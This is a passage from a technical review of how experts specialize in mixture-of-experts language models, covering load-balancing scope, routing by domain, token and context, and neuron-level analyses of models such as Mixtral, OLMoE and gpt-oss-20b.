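Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. The penalty is lowest when fᵢ and Pᵢ are each the same for every expert.

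Large models train on many processors at once. Each processor receives a micro-batch, which may contain only a few text sequences, often from one domain. Together the micro-batches make up the global batch. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demons in the Detail* that most open training software calculates the penalty within each micro-batch and then averages the results.

For example, a layer might have two experts, A and B, and send each token to one of them. One processor has a micro-batch of code and another has a micro-batch of legal text. If A takes all the code and B takes all the legal text, the overall load is even. But A gets every token on the first processor, so the penalty there is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2. B gets every token on the second, where the penalty is also 2. If the router instead splits each kind of text evenly between A and B, both penalties fall to 2 × (0.5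 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1, the minimum.

| Arrangement | Penalty within micro-batches | Penalty over the global batch |
|---|---|---|
| One expert for code, one for legal text | 2 | 1 |
| Both experts share both kinds of text | 1 | 1 |

Training therefore pushes the router to spread both code and legal text over the two experts, even though the specialists would have shared the work equally. If the processors first combine their counts, the specialists incur no extra penalty. Either way, the experts can still divide tokens by type, as long as each text contains a suitable mix. Zoph and colleagues had given a similar reason for the lack of language specialists in their multilingual model.

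Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, tested this by training models with both kinds of balancing. With micro-batch balancing, the experts' shares were nearly flat on English literature and only slightly uneven on code and mathematics, where no expert was chosen more than 15% of the time. With global-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 20% on mathematics. (An even spread would have given at most 6.25% in these models.)

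The models also got better at predicting text, with lower perplexity at all three sizes. The table's middle columns show the number of sequences over which the system balanced the load.

| Model size (total parameters) | Narrow balancing | Wide balancing | Perplexity, narrow | Perplexity, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 512 | 8.167 | 8.038 |
| 15 billion | 16 | 512 | 5.778 | 5.603 |
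| 43 billion | 8 | 128, with counts accumulated over successive steps | 5.862 | 5.779 |

A larger batch contains more tokens and more varied ones, so the gain might have come from a more reliable estimate of the load. To check, Qiu and colleagues calculated the balance from a random sample of the global batch that had only as many tokens as a micro-batch. The smallest model then reached a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch, so the variety of the tokens explained the gain. Weakening the micro-batch penalty to an eighth of its usual strength hardly helped, giving a perplexity of 8.159.

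The earlier training switched from micro-batch to global-batch balancing, the lower the perplexity. In longer runs of the smallest model, perplexity was 7.383 with micro-batch balancing throughout, 7.322 with a switch halfway through training, 7.283 with a switch after a tenth of training, and 7.199 with global-batch balancing throughout. This fits the finding that routers settle early.

Qiu and colleagues point to concurrent work on DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, whose developers also balanced the load over whole batches. They relied mainly on a small bonus added to each expert's score, which they adjusted according to how busy the expert was, rather than on a penalty. In a comparison of two 16-billion-parameter models on three domains from The Pile, the experts' loads differed more by domain with this method than with a penalty calculated within each sequence. The two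 models differed in both the method and the scope of balancing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scope on specialization.

For prediction error, the DeepSeek developers did separate the effect of the balancing method from that of its scope. In models with 1 billion parameters, the error on held-out text was 2.258 with the penalty applied within sequences, and 2.253 with either the bonus method or a penalty applied over the whole batch. In models with 3 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 2.085 and 2.080. The small gains came from the wider scope, whichever method was used.

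### Applying the explanations to Mixtral

Qiu and colleagues suggested that micro-batch balancing partly explains the flat domain shares in Mixtral and OpenMoE. For Mixtral this is a guess, since Jiang and colleagues described no balancing term. Comparing Mixtral with other models doesn't reveal a single cause either.

| Model | Start of training | Experts per token | Routing by domain | Routing by token ID |
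|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Probably copies of Mistral 7B | 2 of 8 | Nearly flat | Weak |
| OpenMoE | From scratch | 2 of 32 | Nearly flat | Strong |
| OLMoE | From scratch | 8 of 64 | Strong for some domains | Strong |

OpenMoE shows that domain shares can be nearly flat without upcycling. Upcycling may still explain why Mixtral's token preferences are weak, since the two models trained from scratch both have strong ones. OLMoE's experts specialized by domain even though its developers also used a balancing penalty, so such a penalty does not always prevent domain specialization. OLMoE's training data may have made specialization easier. About 95% of the tokens came from general web pages and only 0.5% from ArXiv, and the developers shuffled the documents, so a scientific paper would usually have shared its batch with web pages. An expert could have processed most of the paper's tokens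 without upsetting the balance across experts.

None of these groups tested either explanation on Mixtral's own training. A proper test would need at least four models of Mixtral's design, one for each combination of copied or fresh experts and balancing over small or large batches. Copying and balancing could have acted together, and testing them would not cover the effect of having only eight large experts.

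## Finer measures: context, features, tasks and neurons, 2025 to 2026

The 2024 retests mostly sorted text by its source or by token ID, and both methods ignore context. From 2025, researchers studied smaller units, starting with the meaning of a single word in its sentence.

### One word, two meanings

In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson and colleagues (2025) ran two controlled tests on six models, including Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B. The first test used pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. If routing depended only on the token ID, both kinds of pair would share experts equally often.

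In all six models, the word's uses in the two sentences shared fewer experts when the senses differed (p < 0.001, averaged over layers). The gap was widest in the middle layers and tended to grow with model size. The second test kept the context and replaced the word with one of similar or different meaning, and routing again depended on meaning.

The effect is clear but small, with gaps in normalized overlap of only a few hundredths. It may be smaller still in ordinary text, because the researchers placed the word in a request to define it, which makes its sense unusually important. Even so, Mixtral's router does respond to meaning in context, which the charts of expert shares could not show.

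### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, attribute such results to the simplicity of the router, which only takes weighted sums of the hidden state. They prove that two tokens' scores can differ by at most the distance between their hidden states along the directions in which hidden states vary most, multiplied by the router's sensitivity to those directions, plus a usually small remainder for all other directions. Tokens with similar hidden states therefore get similar scores and usually the same experts, though a small difference can change the choice when experts' scores are nearly tied.

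Their abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but similarity is only sufficient. They compared pairs of tokens from 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models, and they acknowledge that their plots include many pairs with similar router scores but very different hidden states. Mixtral's router turns 4,096 numbers into eight scores, so a hidden state can change in at least 4,088 independent directions without changing any score, which means unrelated kinds of text can share an expert.

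The argument also doesn't specify what the hidden states represent. Token ID, grammar and topic all affect them, so the limit is compatible with every account of specialization so far. To separate the effect of a token from that of its context, Wang and colleagues ran an everyday text and a programming text, both containing the word "apple", through gpt-oss-20b. This OpenAI model has 24 layers and uses four of 32 experts per token. In the first layer, "apple" went to mostly the same experts in both texts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result.

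This contradicts OpenMoE's finding that routing follows the token ID regardless of context. Wang and colleagues believe that OpenMoE had not trained for long enough, but they did not test this. Their own evidence is one word and one sentence in one model, though it agrees with the larger test on word senses.

They also give a theoretical reason why balancing within small batches may suppress domain specialists. In a simplified model, each hidden state is the sum of a part common to the whole batch and a part specific to the token. They prove that a well-balanced router must ignore the common part. If a batch contains only code, the common part presumably includes whatever marks the text as code, so training would discourage the router from using that information.

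Even with this account, routing can be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues took solutions by 60 models to 30 competition math problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Two solutions to the same problem by different writers shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same share as two solutions by one writer to different problems. A writer's style therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the specific problem does, though the results are limited evidence about broad subjects because all the problems were mathematical.

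Routing can also change once a model starts generating text. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon went to nearly the same experts while the model was reading them, but the expert choices diverged as it generated an answer to the question. The researchers suspect that the fixed format of the model's replies causes the divergence, and removing the chat formatting around the prompt reduced it. Tests that only feed in prompts may therefore miss some specialization.

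Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that a small "Standing Committee" of experts receives most of the router's weight in all nine subject areas of a multiple-choice exam. By default, however, they measured routing only at the last token of each question.

### Experts as narrow task performers

Experts might also specialize in tasks rather than subjects. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes an expert in OLMoE's last layer that responds inside LaTeX formatting commands and makes closing brackets more likely, so "science expert" would be a poor label for it. Another expert completes chemical terms from fragments such as the "amine" in "glutamine", and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. A few experts resemble domain specialists, including one for patents and legal documents.

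They produced these labels automatically. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it made its largest contributions to the hidden state, along with the words those contributions made more likely. A language model then summarized the expert's role in a one-sentence label. A second language model used this label to judge 20 new passages. The expert was active in half of them.

They scored the judgments by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found). Most labels scored above 0.8.

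They also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written from the labels alone. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, "the" should activate the expert, which should then promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped the expert 80% of the time.

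Neither figure means much by itself. OLMoE uses eight of 64 experts per token, so being among the top eight requires little more than being selected, and a randomly chosen expert would go unselected 87.5% of the time. But the difference between matching and non-matching sentences shows that the labels help predict routing.

To check the result without labels, Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters of similar words and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 narrow clusters than with 10 broad ones. They took this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because splitting clusters more finely can never lower this measure and usually raises it.

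The method's main weakness is that it bases each label on the expert's strongest responses. An OLMoE expert processes one token in eight on average, but LaTeX brackets make up far less than an eighth of ordinary text, so the bracket expert probably does much else.

### Experts as mixtures of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that this other work is typically a collection of unrelated specialties. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a hidden state into features, many of which match recognizable concepts. For each expert, they found the 20 features that did most to get it selected, had a language model describe each one, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

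The 20 features of an expert are more closely related than a random set, but far from sharing a single theme. They fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, at the deepest layer tested in each. Features with a single theme would all fall into one cluster, while a random selection would occupy about 16.6, assuming clusters of equal size.

One gpt-oss-20b expert responds to words for bruises and other injuries, names of electronic components such as "diode", the last pieces of brand names, and punctuation in code. These are hard to group under one subject or task. The average of 11 clusters is weaker evidence, because an expert that did specialize in medicine could also have features in several clusters, such as anatomy, drugs and symptoms.

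Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated specialties share an expert because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere with each other. Injuries and diodes, for example, seldom appear in the same text.

They also repeated Mixtral's test on The Pile with gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources and examining layers 4, 12 and 20. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. If 8% of all tokens but 24% of an expert's tokens come from Github, the ratio is 3.

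Most ratios were close to 1 or below it. If each source had a dedicated expert, most would have been near zero and a few very high. However, some of the newer model's experts did have strong preferences for Github or ArXiv. The researchers also note that real domains may span more than one source.

### How much the token alone predicts

Lasy and colleagues also measured how well the token ID alone predicts routing. They counted how often each token went to each expert and used the counts to predict the experts for new text. The F1 score was 0.56 in layer 11 of OLMoE and 0.30 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for predictions from autoencoder features.

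The chance level for these scores is the F1 score from always answering "yes", which is 2p / (1 + p) when a fraction p of cases are positive. Both models send each token to an eighth of their experts, so the chance level is about 0.22. Compared with that, the token ID is quite informative in OLMoE but barely helps in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b.

That layer had the lowest token-only score of the five they tested in gpt-oss-20b:

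| Basis of prediction | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ID | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Token ID and previous token | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

At layer 4, a token and its predecessor predict routing almost as well as the features do. By layer 20, the features predict it far better. This fits the "apple" test, in which context mattered more in later layers. The dip at layer 16 may come from the autoencoder, which reproduced the hidden states least accurately there.

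### Why the two sets of explanation scores differ

Lasy and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of experts, based on 45 features for each. These scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. The scores are not comparable with those above 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, because the tests had different shares of positive passages. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 in Herbst and colleagues' test, where half the passages were positive, but 0.26 in the later test, where 15% were.

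A more realistic judge's F1 score would also depend heavily on the mix of positive and negative passages. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of positive passages and 20% of negative ones. With 10 of each, it makes eight correct and two false identifications, and its F1 score is 0.80. With 15 positive and 85 negative passages, the same error rates produce 12 correct and 17 false identifications, and the score falls to 0.55.

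The tests also used different criteria for descriptions. Herbst and colleagues drew their positive passages from an expert's strongest responses and accepted a rough match. Lasy and colleagues used a wider range of passages and required the context to match. When they applied the earlier method in their own test, it scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

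Both accounts can be partly right. An expert may respond most strongly to one narrow task and still process many unrelated tokens. A label based on its strongest responses would then be accurate but describe only a small share of the tokens it processes.

### Taking part in a domain

Several other recent studies appear to have found language or code experts. Lasy and colleagues cite research in which a model kept most of its programming ability after losing half its experts, and some experts in multilingual models were more active for particular languages. They reply that these experts help process a language or perform a task but may also do many other things.

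For example, suppose that Spanish makes up 1% of all tokens, and that one expert processes 60% of Spanish tokens but only 12.5% of tokens overall. Only 0.6 / 12.5 = 4.8% of the tokens it processes are Spanish, although it looks like a Spanish expert because it is 4.8 times as likely to process a Spanish token as an average one.

OLMoE's domain measure would give this expert 60%. That figure would help someone decide which experts to keep in a Spanish-only model, but removing the expert could affect more than Spanish.

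### Neurons inside the experts

An expert with several specialties may use different parts of itself for each. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for such divisions in six models, not including Mixtral. Each expert in these models has 512 to 1,536 neurons. A neuron calculates one number from the hidden state, multiplies a fixed list of weights by that number, and adds the result to the expert's output. The researchers measured a neuron's importance for a text by the size of these additions, scaled by the router's weight for the expert.

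They used nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each appeared both as free text and as multiple-choice questions, and code appeared only as free text. For each group, they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two separate samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different groups. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

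The groups differ in format as well as subject. Free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35% of their important neurons, averaged over several selection sizes. But when Zhou and colleagues compared only groups in the same format, overlap was still much higher within a group than between groups.

Vocabulary could also explain the result, since medical texts contain medical words. To control for this, the researchers repeated the measurement using only tokens that occurred in every sample of every group. The table gives the percentage of important neurons in common.

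| Model | Same group, all tokens | Different groups, all tokens | Same group, shared tokens | Different groups, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66 | 16 | 72 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66 | 20 | 73 | 30 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66 | 19 | 73 | 30 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70 | 19 | 75 | 33 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58 | 15 | 74 | 36 |
| OLMoE | 74 | 24 | 86 | 48 |

Overlap between different groups rose, so vocabulary explains part of the difference. But 74–91% of the original gap remained, which means the same token uses different neurons in different kinds of text. The control covers only six to 11 distinct tokens per model, because few tokens occur in all of Chinese, code and English. The tokens it covers are probably very common symbols, and words with more content might behave differently.

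Routing alone doesn't explain the result either, so the same expert must use different neurons for different kinds of text. If each expert ranked its neurons in the same order for every kind of text, the groups would differ only in how many important neurons each expert supplied. Zhou and colleagues calculated that different groups would then share 29–49% of their important neurons, well above the measured 15–24%.

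Mixed experts can hide domain structure. Suppose two experts each have some neurons for code and others for legal text, and each receives half the tokens from each domain. Each expert's share of the tokens would be the same for code as for legal text, and even counting nouns and verbs separately, as in the earlier two-domain example, would not reveal the domain structure.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, the important neurons differed greatly between groups, but routing counts alone would suggest little specialization. The experts with unusually many of a group's important neurons received 27% of that group's expert assignments and 23% of the assignments for other groups. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the corresponding figures were 40% and 14%, so the neurons and the routing both suggest domain preferences.

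The experts' internal organization also keeps changing after routing has largely settled. In OLMoE, rankings of neurons by importance at the first and last pre-training checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34.

All six models are mixtures of experts, so these results don't show whether an ordinary model's single feed-forward block would divide its neurons the same way. Herbst and colleagues compared the two designs by testing how well single neurons detect 58 concepts, such as word classes and elements of code. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models did better than those in ordinary models, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts per token. Mixtral, which uses a quarter, did better than comparable ordinary models but noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth. The comparison somewhat favours mixture-of-experts models, because the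 researchers took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave those models more candidates.
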